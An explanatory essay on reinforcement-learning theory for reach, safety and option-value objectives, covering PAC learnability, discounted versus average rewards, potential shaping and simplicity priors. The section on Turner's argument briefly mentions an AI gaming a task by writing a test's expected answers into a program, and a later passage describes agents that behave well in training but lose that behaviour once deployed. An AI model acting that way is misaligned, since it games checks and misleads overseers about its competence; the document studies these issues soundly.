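Most of the theory covers reach objectives and safety objectives. An agent meets a safety objective by never leaving a set of safe states. Under either kind of objective, the agent's score is its probability of success. Remaining able to return to the start is neither kind. But if the agent is given a fixed table of the states from which it can return, staying in those states is a safety objective.

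### Translating without the map

Alur and colleagues ask when a designer can replace a reachability objective with rewards for an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities. The agent knows the states, actions and targets, and it has a simulator that it can reset to the start and move forward one action at a time. The translation from objective to rewards can't use the probabilities either, so it has to produce the same rewards whatever they are.

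A translation preserves optimal policies if, under every map, each policy that is best for the rewards is also best for the original objective. This is weaker than robust equivalence, because the two objectives may rank all the other policies differently. Alur and colleagues also define a stricter property, for learners that come close to the optimum without finding it. A translation preserves near-optimal policies if, for any chosen distance, such as 0.01, every policy that gets close enough to the best possible reward also scores within that distance of the best original score. The required closeness may depend on the map.

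The translation may add to the world as long as the simulator can still run the result. For example, it can attach a memory to each state, or discount rewards by ending the run at random. Neither change requires knowing the original probabilities.

### Why discounted rewards fail

Suppose an agent can try to reach a target in two ways, and gets a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by γᴺ if it arrives at step N. The fast way succeeds at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. The slow way spends step 1 moving to another place, and then has a 0.01 chance of reaching the target at each later step. The slow way succeeds in the end with probability 1, so it is the better policy under the reach objective. The discounted values are

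fast: 0.9γ  
slow: 0.01γ² / (1 − 0.99γ)

| Discount factor | Fast way | Slow way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.493 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.908 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.990 |

The order is right only if γ is above 0.9/0.901, or about 0.9989. This threshold depends on the probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. If the slow way had a 0.0001 chance per step instead of 0.01, γ would have to be above about 0.99999.

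A more complicated reward doesn't help. Theorem 1 of Alur and colleagues describes a world with four states and two actions for which no discounted reward preserves optimal policies under every map, even if the reward depends on the whole history. The proof builds a bad map for any reward and discount factor the designer might choose:

1. Begin with a map without chance. One action leads straight to the target, and the other leads to a waiting room that the agent never leaves. To get this map right, the rewards must favour the first history by some margin.
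2. Find a step after which all remaining rewards add up to no more than half the margin. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a margin of 1, this happens after 29 steps.
3. Let the agent leave the waiting room for the target with a tiny probability at each step. After 29 steps it is almost certainly still waiting, so it has the same rewards as if it were going to wait forever. Whatever it gets later is too little to make up the difference.
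4. Let the direct action fail occasionally, but so rarely that it still earns more on average.

The rewards now favour the direct action, although only the waiting room leads to the target with probability 1. Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety objectives.

A designer who knows the map can avoid the problem by choosing a discount factor close enough to 1. This works for every objective in linear temporal logic. The construction, which Alur and colleagues take from earlier work, combines the environment with an automaton. Each map has a threshold above which the best policies for the rewards are also best for the formula, but calculating it requires the map's probabilities. For a similar construction with a different parameter, people in practice pick a large default value and hope it is large enough.

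### Average rewards

Theorem 2 avoids the problem by using the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The reward machine for a reach objective has two memory states. It gives a reward of 0 per step until the agent visits the target and 1 per step from then on. The average over an infinite run is then 1 if the agent ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of arriving, which is 0.9 for the fast way and 1 for the slow way. For a safety objective, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent leaves the safe states and 0 afterwards.

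This translation needs no information about the map, but it may take a long time to tell from the averages which policy is better. In the example, the fast way has the higher expected average over any run shorter than about 1,000 steps. If the second route were slower, that threshold would be higher.

Average rewards work less well for "return to the start infinitely often", the only linear-time formula that could have been equivalent to always being able to return. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for every step at the start. An agent that always returns once every 1,000 steps averages 0.001. Another agent has a 0.99 chance of staying at the start forever and a 0.01 chance of never returning, so its expected average is 0.99. The first agent always meets the objective, but the second gets nearly a thousand times the reward. Theorem 3 generalizes this example to every finite machine whose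 rules don't refer to the environment's particular states and actions.

### Small errors in the map

An agent that learns from samples has only estimates of the probabilities. Under discounted rewards, a small enough error in those estimates can cause only a small loss. Alur and colleagues show in Theorem 7 that this guarantee does not hold for safety objectives, using an example adapted from earlier work.

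Suppose an agent on a roof has to avoid ever falling. In the true map, it is safe forever if it stands still and certain to fall if it jumps. In the agent's estimate, each of these probabilities is wrong by 0.001. Standing still then carries a 0.001 chance of falling at every step, so an agent that never moves is sure to fall eventually. Jumping has a 0.001 chance of landing on a balcony where the agent is safe forever. The best policy under the estimate is therefore to jump at once, and it would be the same if the errors were one in a billion. In the true map, jumping scores 0 and standing still scores 1.

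Theorem 8 uses the roof example to show that no translation from safety objectives to discounted rewards can preserve near-optimal policies, even if it adds memory or random endings to the world. The true map and the estimate have the same states and actions, so the translation changes them in the same way and produces two nearly identical worlds. Under discounted rewards, the best policy for one must be nearly best for the other. If the translation preserved near-optimal policies, jumping would therefore be nearly best in the true map, but it is the worst thing the agent can do there.

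The proof requires that each step in the new world use at most one step of the simulator, or at least a bounded number.

### No bound on the number of samples

A designer might abandon rewards and look for an algorithm that learns the original objective directly. The usual standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. An objective is PAC learnable if some algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with high probability from a number of samples that can be bounded in advance. The bound may depend on the number of states and actions, the size of the objective, the tolerance and the acceptable risk of failure, but not on the unknown probabilities. Alur and colleagues use a version in which the algorithm outputs a policy after every step and the bound limits how many of these policies are not near-optimal. Discounted rewards are PAC learnable with a bound that grows only polynomially.

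According to Theorem 9, safety objectives are not PAC learnable. The proof is easiest to follow with an agent that starts in one room and can move to a second, but can't come back. One of the rooms has a gas leak that kills the agent with a tiny probability at each step, and the other is safe. An agent that stays in the leaky room is certain to die eventually, so no policy is good both when the leak is in the first room and when it is in the second. For example, a policy that is nearly sure to stay in the first room is nearly sure to fail if the leak is there.

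Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with 90 percent confidence, to output at most a million bad policies, and the leak kills the agent once in 20 million steps on average. The chance of getting through the first 2,000,001 steps without seeing the leak is a little over 90 percent, and the data are then the same whichever room is leaking. So the probability that the agent sees no leak and the guarantee holds is at least 0.8 if the leak is in the first room, and at least 0.8 if it is in the second. For the guarantee to hold, more than half of the 2,000,001 policies output in these steps must be good for the room that is leaking. No policy is good in both cases, so the same output can't satisfy the guarantee for both, and the two probabilities can't add up to 1.6. If the guarantee allows more bad policies, a rarer leak leads to the same contradiction.

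Alur and colleagues say that a modified proof shows that reach objectives are not PAC learnable. For example, suppose an agent must choose permanently between two rooms, each with a lever. One lever never works, and the other opens a way to the target once in 20 million pulls on average. An agent that keeps pulling the working lever will reach the target with probability 1, but the samples don't show which lever works. Average rewards aren't PAC learnable either, because an algorithm that could learn them would also solve safety problems, which are not PAC learnable.

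### Ladders that seldom work

Alur and colleagues prove these theorems for agents that must reach a goal or stay safe. The argument below extends theirs to agents that must remain able to reach a goal.

Suppose the pit in the two-lamp world has a ladder that works once in 1,000 tries on average and otherwise leaves the agent at the bottom. Because the agent can keep trying, it can return to S from the pit with probability 1. But if a learner tries the ladder 1,000 times, there is a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, that every try fails and its data are the same as if the pit had no exit.

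| Chance that the ladder works | Chance that 1,000 tries all fail | Tries for a 95 percent chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 | about 3 million |

A single success proves that there is a way out, but no number of failures proves that there isn't one.

Now suppose that both lamps look like traps, but that just one of the exits, either the ladder in the pit or the door at L, works very occasionally. As before, the lamp with the exit scores 1 and the other scores 0. Whatever an algorithm's sample bound, the exit can be so rare that the algorithm probably won't see it within that many samples. It can then only guess, and even an agent that tosses a coin to choose a lamp gets only 0.5. The two-lamp objective is therefore not PAC learnable, although the agent acts for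 only two steps. The difficulty comes entirely from the −1 for having no route back, because a route of any length and any positive probability counts.

The same ladder affects the measures of option value differently. It changes the yes-or-no test at P from no to yes, and in map 2 it raises the number of reachable states from 1 to 4, however rarely it works. Discounted reachability hardly changes if the ladder rarely works. With γ = 0.9, a ladder that works once in 1,000 tries gives P a discounted reachability of S of about 0.009, so a learner that has missed the ladder is off by less than 0.01. POWER at a fixed discount factor and empowerment over a fixed number of steps also change smoothly with the probabilities. This is a good reason to prefer these three measures when an agent has to learn option value from samples, provided that very slow routes are unimportant.

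### What makes a bound possible

One remedy is to tell the learner the smallest transition probability in the map. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger that uses this information to PAC learn reach objectives. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p, the chance of missing one in n tries is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, a learner that has seen the ladder fail 2,995 times can conclude that there is no way out, with at most a 5 percent risk of missing one that exists. A designer can often read p from a simulator's code, but for a real pit p would be a guess, and the guarantee would fail if the guess were too high.

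PAC learning is also possible when the learner knows which transitions can occur, even without knowing their probabilities. Alur and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu that uses this information. It is even more useful for the yes-or-no test, because the learner can determine whether there is a route back by searching the possible transitions, without taking any samples.

The other remedies change the objective. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a temporal logic in which later events count for less. "Eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first becomes true after n steps. "Always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first becomes false after n steps, and 1 if it never does. With λ = 0.9, an agent that stays safe for 44 steps and then dies scores 0.99. In the two-room example, a leak that kills once in 20 million steps lowers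 the agent's expected score by less than a millionth. Choosing either room is therefore near-optimal, and the learner doesn't have to find out which one is leaking. Every formula in this logic is PAC learnable as long as all its discount factors are below 1.

Discounting can change a formula's meaning, though. In ordinary logic, no history satisfies "Always p, and eventually not p". The discounted version takes the lower of the two parts' scores, so the agent does best by keeping p true until the two scores are about equal. This takes 7 steps with λ = 0.9 and 69 steps with λ = 0.99, and the agent needs enough memory to count them. If a formula contains different discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory. In the 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues leave open whether a program can always compute an optimal policy for such a formula from a known map. If all the factors are equal,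 a reward machine reproduces the scores exactly, so designers can use existing learning algorithms.

Discounting also doesn't turn "always eventually at the start" into an option-value objective. With both discount factors at 0.9, an agent in map 1 scores 0.91 if it walks back and forth between S and the corridor, but 0.1 if it goes to L and stays there, even though the door is open.

### Objectives that depend on a finite part of the history

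Discounted rewards and discounted logic are both learnable because they are uniformly continuous. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps H after which the rest of the history can change the score by no more than that tolerance. For discounted rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, H is 66. A reach objective has no such H for any tolerance below 1, because an agent that hasn't arrived after H steps may still arrive on the next step and score 1, or never arrive and score 0.

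Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC learnable. In their proof, they ignore everything after step H, treat each possible history up to that point as a separate state, and give the whole score as a reward at step H. This produces a fixed-length task with ordinary rewards, which an existing algorithm can learn. The designer can make the errors from the cutoff and from learning as small as they like.

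The method can be impractically slow. With four states, two actions and H = 66, there are about 4 × 10⁵⁹ sequences of states and actions. Yang and colleagues don't require the number of samples to be polynomial, because they want to separate objectives with some bound on that number from those with none. Discounted rewards have much faster algorithms, but the general theorem doesn't imply that other objectives do.

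They also prove that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is computable, meaning that a program can read the history and print the score to any accuracy. The program has to stop reading before it prints an answer, so the answer can depend only on what it has read. Another program can use this one to calculate H for any tolerance. Computability is easier to check than learnability itself, since it involves no environments or learning algorithms. An example in their appendix shows that it isn't necessary for PAC learning, though they conjecture that it covers most if not all of the PAC-learnable objectives in the literature.

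The objectives they show to be learnable include the discounted construction whose optimal policies are also optimal for a temporal-logic formula only when its discount factors are close enough to 1. A learner can therefore have a full PAC guarantee for the rewards and still learn a bad policy for the formula. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the learner would reliably learn to take the fast way.

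According to Alur and colleagues, the same three researchers showed earlier that a formula in ordinary linear temporal logic is PAC learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Return within ten steps" meets this condition, but "return eventually" doesn't.

The later-test translation is therefore PAC learnable if the test has a deadline. In a test that allows ten tries, a ladder that works once in 1,000 tries is worth only about 0.01, so a learner that misses it loses little. Without a deadline, the test is a reach objective, and no bound exists. Fixed tables and policy-copying utilities over a fixed number of steps are also PAC learnable, but only because someone worked out the answer from the map beforehand. The map-dependent utility is not a function of the history, so the theorems of Yang and colleagues don't apply to it. If it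 uses the yes-or-no test and the agent has to learn the map, the rare ladder rules out a bound.

### Learning in the limit

A weaker guarantee is that the scores of an algorithm's policies converge to the best possible score with probability 1. Nobody can say in advance how long this will take. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm has this guarantee for all of linear temporal logic.

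Palasamudram and colleagues credit Le and others (2024) with the first such algorithm. It translates the formula into average rewards in a world that combines the environment with an automaton, then solves a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. In the example with the fast and slow ways, the discount factors might be 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and the agent would switch to the slow way at 0.999. In any finite environment, some discount factor is high enough to produce the right policy, and the sequence eventually passes it. Palasamudram and colleagues object that a discount factor isn't part of the original problem, so the proof gives little idea of when the right policy will appear. They add that Le and others did not implement the method.

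Their own algorithm works in stages and doesn't use rewards. In stage k, it assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ. It runs the simulator many times, estimates the map and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the chance of reaching the target from each state. If the agent can circle forever within a group of states, their upper bounds may never fall. For example, when two states lead only to each other, each one's upper bound is calculated from the other's, so if both start at 1, both stay at 1. The algorithm therefore merges such a group into a single state and sets the value of staying there to 0 if the group contains no target. It then picks the policy that looks best.

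The tolerance and the acceptable risk of error in stage k are also 1/2ᵏ. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. At some stage, the assumed smallest probability is no higher than the true one. From then on, enough simulations make each stage's policy near-optimal, with a risk of error of at most 1/2ᵏ.
2. There are only finitely many policies with one fixed action per state, so there is a gap between the best score and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy has to be optimal.
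3. The risks 1/2ᵏ have a finite sum. By a standard theorem of probability, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages then go wrong, with probability 1.

In the example, the smallest probability is 0.01 and the gap between the two ways is 0.1. The assumed minimum first falls below 0.01 in stage 7, where it is 1/128, and the tolerance in that stage is already well below the gap. The risk of any mistake from stage 7 onward is at most 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/64. If the ladder worked once in 1,000 tries, the assumption would first hold in stage 10. The algorithm cannot detect when the assumed minimum and the tolerance have both become small enough, since that would require knowing the smallest probability and the gap.

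This guarantee is stronger than convergence of scores, because after some stage every policy is exactly optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues also calculate how small the gap can be if all probabilities are fractions. For four states, two actions and probabilities in thousandths, their formula guarantees only that the gap is at least about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁶. The tolerance doesn't fall below that until stage 184. Real gaps are usually much larger.

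They tested an implementation ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks. The policies settled after two stages in the median benchmark and after seven in the slowest, which took between 55 and 569 million samples. In a benchmark about philosophers who share forks, the agent had an optimal policy by stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. An agent may therefore act optimally long before it has proof that it does. On the largest benchmark, the agent found an optimal policy after seeing 3.9 percent of the 27,766 states.

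The experiments don't test the guarantee itself, because it requires far too many simulations to run. Even if ten steps were always enough to judge a policy, the formula for stage 7 would require more than 10⁵⁰ samples of every relevant transition. The implementation uses a much smaller number, which grows with the square of k. It also needs a stopping rule, which the theoretical algorithm doesn't have. One benchmark is uninformative because the best possible chance of success rounds to 0.00, so every policy would match it.

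Another shortcut that matters for option value is the implementation's assumption that a run is stuck after n² steps without reaching a new state, where n is the number of states. In a four-state world this is 16 steps, and a ladder that works once in 1,000 tries fails 16 times in a row with probability 0.98. Palasamudram and colleagues expect millions of runs to make up for this. That is reasonable for such a ladder, but millions of runs probably wouldn't be enough for one that works once in a billion tries.

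Alur and colleagues left four problems open. Le and others and the staged algorithm both give a positive answer to the one about convergence in the limit. The staged algorithm directly handles only reachability objectives, but there are known ways to reduce the rest of linear temporal logic to them. A second problem is to find a translation from temporal logic to rewards that preserves optimal policies and is allowed to extend the environment. The translation by Le and others, which uses average rewards, appears to solve it. It probably also solves a third problem, which is to find a reward machine with average rewards on the original environment, since a deterministic automaton can serve as the machine's memory. This wouldn't contradict Theorem 3, because the machine may be different for each set of states and actions.

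Neither result settles the remaining problem of whether a translation to discounted rewards can preserve near-optimal policies if each step in the new world may use any number of steps in the original. Alur and colleagues warn that even if such a translation exists, simulating a single step of it might take arbitrarily long.

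## Which version a preference for simplicity selects

Guarantees from learning theory apply to the policy an algorithm outputs. When the policy is a neural network, they don't specify which goals or habits the network has learned. Several could produce the same actions in training but different actions on a map the network wasn't trained on. A common guess is that training tends to produce the simplest of them.

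### The reward and the acquired goal

In training, a reward is a number that the algorithm uses to adjust the network. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that people wrongly assume a trained system will want the reward itself. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active just before it, which recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, its training so far will have given it no reason to press it.

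Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that selecting for high reward is not enough reason to expect training to produce such agents, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people mostly don't set out to maximize it.

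The two-lamp world has the same ambiguity. An agent trained only in map 1, with any of the four translations as its reward, does best by going to L. It might learn to seek L, to seek lamps it can leave, to get the reward, or just to press the same two buttons. All four of these goals or habits produce the same behaviour in map 1.

Some learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy for their reward. Turner objects that the proofs require the agent to try everything, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. The objection is weaker when the agent trains in a simulator, because the designer can reset it after a fatal mistake. But the proofs still cover only the training environment.

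Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely after they lead to reward and don't plan with a model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), the writer gwern argued in reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A clear case is an agent that searches possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Critics add that even a policy-gradient method could produce a network that plans this way internally.

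Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, that an agent can't start seeking reward early in training because it has no concept of reward yet. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. Turner still expects that training alone won't produce reward optimizers, and distinguishes them from systems that find an unintended way to complete a task, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program.

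The distinction matters whichever side of this argument is right. Even if a translation is a perfect reward for training, the agent can acquire a different goal.

### Rewards with the same best policy

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, without wanting the agent to care about those rewards for their own sake. This can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

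Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, avoid this with potential shaping, the kind of bonus that gave every policy in map 1 the same total:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and Φ can be any function of the state, not just the ability to return. The proof that this preserves the best policies, which Klassen sets out step by step, is short:

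1. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. It satisfies Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′.
2. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation. This gives Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
3. The new equation is the one in step 1 with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the value. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ is the optimal value under the shaped reward.
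4. Φ(s) is the same for every action in s. Subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

Ng and colleagues also prove that for any other bonus function F, there is some map and some original reward for which adding F changes the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result from bonuses to all changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

Shaping can have a large effect on how fast an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action and corrects it after every step. A learner with the bonus makes exactly the same corrections as one that gets no bonus but starts with estimates higher by Φ. Shaping therefore gives the agent a different first guess about the same task. For example, let Φ be 1 in the corridor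 and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, and let each correction move an estimate all the way to its new value. If all estimates start at 0, the first step into the corridor earns a bonus of 0.9, so the estimate for that step rises by 0.9. Without the bonus but with initial estimates of 1 in the corridor, it rises by 0.9 × 1, the same amount.

Poor initial value estimates can slow learning even if the shaping is ideal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a 25 by 25 grid with the true optimal value as Φ, which makes the shaped reward zero for every optimal action and negative for every other. With initial estimates of 0, the agent learned quickly, and a shift of just 0.01 made its performance settle sooner. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, it still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. By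 Wiewiora's result, changing all the initial estimates by a constant is the same as adding that constant to Φ everywhere except at the goal, so these runs amount to training on different rewards that rank policies in the same order.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. They ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of the roughly 5,000 that made the intended policy optimal, and counted how often the agent's preferred action was the intended one. The counts differed widely. Agents tended to learn faster when the intended policy would have stayed optimal even with a much lower discount factor, because they needed less foresight to identify the best action.

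They also compared two rewards on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. One gives 1 at the goal and 0 before it, and the other gives −1 per step until the agent arrives. These are the same reward up to shaping and scale. Shaping with a potential of 1 everywhere except at the goal turns the first into −0.05 per step and 0 on arrival, and multiplying by 20 gives the second. The agent learned much faster from the step penalty. With initial estimates of 0, an untried action looks better than one that has already been penalized, so the agent keeps trying new actions. Under the goal reward, it wanders at random until it reaches the goal, which takes about 3,500 steps on average in this chain and can take exponentially long in other environments.

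*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) provides weaker evidence on this point. The researchers used a linear program to design a reward for two very cautious policies, and Q-learning found one of these policies faster under the designed reward than under the usual rewards for reaching a flag and avoiding a fire. But the usual rewards favour slightly different policies, so the agents weren't learning the same task.

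By Sowerby and colleagues' measure, policy-copying is the easiest of the four translations to learn from, but it also carries over worst to new maps. A policy-copying utility rewards each correct action immediately, so the agent needs no foresight. A fixed table delays the reward until the end of step two, and a later test delays it further. The difference in learning speed is negligible in a four-state world but could matter in a large one.

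### Tables and rules over twelve maps

A preference for short descriptions could determine whether an agent memorizes or generalizes. Suppose an agent trains on several 20 by 20 grids, each with its own rectangle of traps, and must learn which cells it can return from. It could memorize two corners of the rectangle for each grid, which takes about 17.3 bits per grid, or it could learn a general rule for working out reachability from any map. Assume the rule takes 200 bits, an invented figure between the 40 and 800 bits used earlier for two different programming languages.

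| Training maps | Memorized tables | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 bits | 200 bits |
| 11 | 190.2 bits | 200 bits |
| 12 | 207.5 bits | 200 bits |
| 50 | 864.4 bits | 200 bits |

The tables are shorter for up to 11 maps, and the rule is shorter from 12 onward. Under a simplicity prior, the relative weight shifts abruptly, from about 900 to 1 in favor of the tables at 11 maps to about 175 to 1 in favor of the rule at 12.

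This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real network, and it leaves out several things that would move the crossover:

- An agent with memorized tables has to recognize which grid it is in. If this costs another 10 bits per grid, the rule is shorter from the eighth map onward.
- The rule takes longer to run. Looking up two corners is almost instant, while a search through 400 cells might take 399 rounds. If every doubling of the running time counts as one more bit, the rule costs about 208.6 bits and is shorter only from the thirteenth map. A network with few layers might not be able to run the search at all.
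- The network may already have some of the parts. If it has learned to find routes for another purpose, the rule might cost only 40 more bits, and would then be shorter from the third map.

A single reward table for all twelve grids would remove the need to recognize each grid, but it may not exist. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that suits them all, even if the task requires the same policies in every environment. They also give an efficient algorithm that, for any finite list of environments, finds a common reward function or determines that none exists.

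A more serious problem is that there is a third candidate besides the tables and the general rule. The traps are the only cells without an exit, so a rule that checks only whether the agent can leave a cell gives the right answer for every cell in every training grid. If this rule takes 50 bits, it is shorter than the tables from the third map onward and always shorter than the general rule, so adding more grids of this kind would never make the general rule the shortest candidate.

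The two-lamp world has the same weakness. In map 1 the agent can leave L but not P, and in map 2 it can leave P but not L, so "can the agent leave?" gives the right answer for both lamps in both maps. It gives the wrong answer if the door at L leads only into a closet with no exit, because the agent can leave L but can't get back to S. A designer who wants the agent to learn the general rule has to include environments like this in training.

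### Behaviour outside the training maps

An agent would behave differently in new environments depending on which translation it acquired as a goal. Suppose it trains in map 1 and then faces one of three new situations. In the first, it is in map 2. In the second, it is still in map 1, but someone has swapped the two buttons at S, so the button that used to open the corridor now sends the agent into the pit. In the third, it is in map 2 and knows that nobody will ask it to return. The table assumes that the agent knows the new map and plans well.

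| Acquired goal | Map 2 | Map 1, buttons swapped | Map 2, no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | L | L | L |
| Map-dependent | P | L | P |
| Later test | P | L | Either lamp |
| Policy-copying | L | P | L |

An agent that wants to be at L and one that repeats its old actions both end up locked in on Map 2, so that map alone doesn't distinguish them. Swapping the buttons does, because the first agent uses its knowledge of the map to find L anyway, while the second presses the familiar button and lands in a pit without an exit.

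The map-dependent and later-test agents behave alike until the request disappears. The later-test agent kept a route open only because it expected to need that route, so without the request it has no reason to prefer either lamp. If training included a test after every run and actual use doesn't, a designer could see good behaviour throughout training and lose it afterward. The map-dependent agent keeps its preference for P as long as its map is right.

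In the grids, memorized tables make no definite prediction for a thirteenth map. A program that stores twelve rectangles needs some rule for handling a new one, such as using the most similar stored grid, but its length on the training maps doesn't determine which rule it uses.

### What has to be simple

These predictions assume that the agent has a goal and a planner. Whether a preference for simplicity favours such an agent depends on whether that preference applies to the policy, the utility function, or the utility function and planner together.

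If the preference for simplicity applies to the utility function alone, the shortest candidate is the function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for that function, so it doesn't explain why the agent learned the one it did. Requiring the utility function to single out the observed behaviour rules this candidate out. The comparison between 17.3 bits per map and 200 bits for the rule then applies, without counting the planner's bits.

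A network has to implement its own planner, so if simplicity applies to the whole policy, the planner's length counts too. If the planner takes 1,000 bits and a list of actions for one grid takes 800 bits, as in the maze, the list is simpler for that grid.

| Training maps | Lists of actions | Tables and planner | Rule and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 bits | 1,017 bits | 1,200 bits |
| 2 | 1,600 bits | 1,035 bits | 1,200 bits |
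| 11 | 8,800 bits | 1,190 bits | 1,200 bits |
| 12 | 9,600 bits | 1,207 bits | 1,200 bits |

With one map, the shortest program is a habit without any goal. With 2 to 11 maps, it is a planner with a memorized goal for each map, and with 12 or more it is a planner with the general rule. The programs in the last two columns both include the planner, so its length affects when planning becomes shorter than habit but not which of those two programs is shorter. In the two-lamp world the habit is even shorter, since "enter the corridor and go on" needs only two choices between two actions. By this argument, an agent trained only in map 1 would repeat those choices.

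The third option is to minimize the combined length of the utility function and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a fixed policy with a utility of zero is among the shortest pairs, so a pair chosen this way can describe what the agent does on the training maps without determining what it wants.

### How much a policy contains about its map

The 800 bits for a list of actions also come up in a recent theorem. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer learns about an environment from being told which policy is optimal there. The observer knows the reward but not the map, and considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. With n states and m actions, the answer is exactly

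n log₂ m bits.

For four states and two actions, this is 4 bits. For 400 cells and four actions, it is 800. The proof has three steps:

1. In almost every map, only one deterministic policy is optimal. The difference between two policies' values is a smooth function of the probabilities (strictly, an analytic one), and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. Harwood and colleagues construct a map where the two values differ, which excludes the first case.
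2. Every policy is optimal in an equally large share of the maps. Swapping the labels of the actions turns any map where one policy is best into a map where another is best, and it doesn't change volumes.
3. There are mⁿ policies. Learning which one is optimal therefore narrows the possible maps to a share of 1/mⁿ, which is worth log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

An optimal policy contains the same amount of information about the map for every non-constant reward function over states. This holds for discounted, finite and average rewards, with a minor exception for one-step tasks. So a more complicated goal doesn't make an optimal policy contain more information about the map.

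The theorem also limits how simple a policy can usually be while remaining optimal. Since all the policies are equally likely to be optimal in a randomly chosen map, no encoding can use fewer than n log₂ m bits on average. An agent with a much shorter policy must therefore usually be suboptimal in random maps. Real environments are more regular than random ones, which is why "take a shortest route to this cell" can replace 800 bits. An agent that receives the map as an input can also have a short policy, because the input supplies the missing bits.

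The theorem mostly doesn't cover option value. When all transition probabilities are equally likely, almost every map gives every transition some positive probability. The agent can then return from everywhere, so the yes-or-no test gives the same answer in every state, which makes it a constant reward, and the theorem excludes those. Discounted reachability varies between states, but it depends on the map, and the theorem assumes a reward fixed in advance. The first step of the proof would need a new argument, though the second would still work because relabelling actions doesn't change what an agent can reach.

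Harwood and colleagues cover only optimal, deterministic policies without memory in fully observed environments. Their result is about information and does not imply that the agent stores anything like a map. They contrast it with earlier work showing that an observer can recover an approximate map from the choices of an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals. A later test with many possible goals would train such an agent. If the agent then has the map in a usable form, a general reachability rule would probably add less complexity.

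### Evidence from neural networks

Description length in a programming language is only a stand-in for whatever makes a function easy for a network to learn. The direct evidence comes from studying which functions networks compute. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work by Teney and colleagues (2024), who found that networks with random weights mostly compute functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of getting a function from random weights can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises, as probability does under a simplicity prior.

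This would explain why networks with far more weights than training examples can still generalize. If most of the weight settings that fit the examples compute simple functions, training is likely to end at one of them. But the absolute probability of any particular function can still be tiny. A 200-bit rule with a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ would take about 10⁶⁰ random draws to find. Training adjusts the weights step by step instead of drawing them at random, so the argument also has to assume that training has roughly the same bias toward simple functions as random draws.

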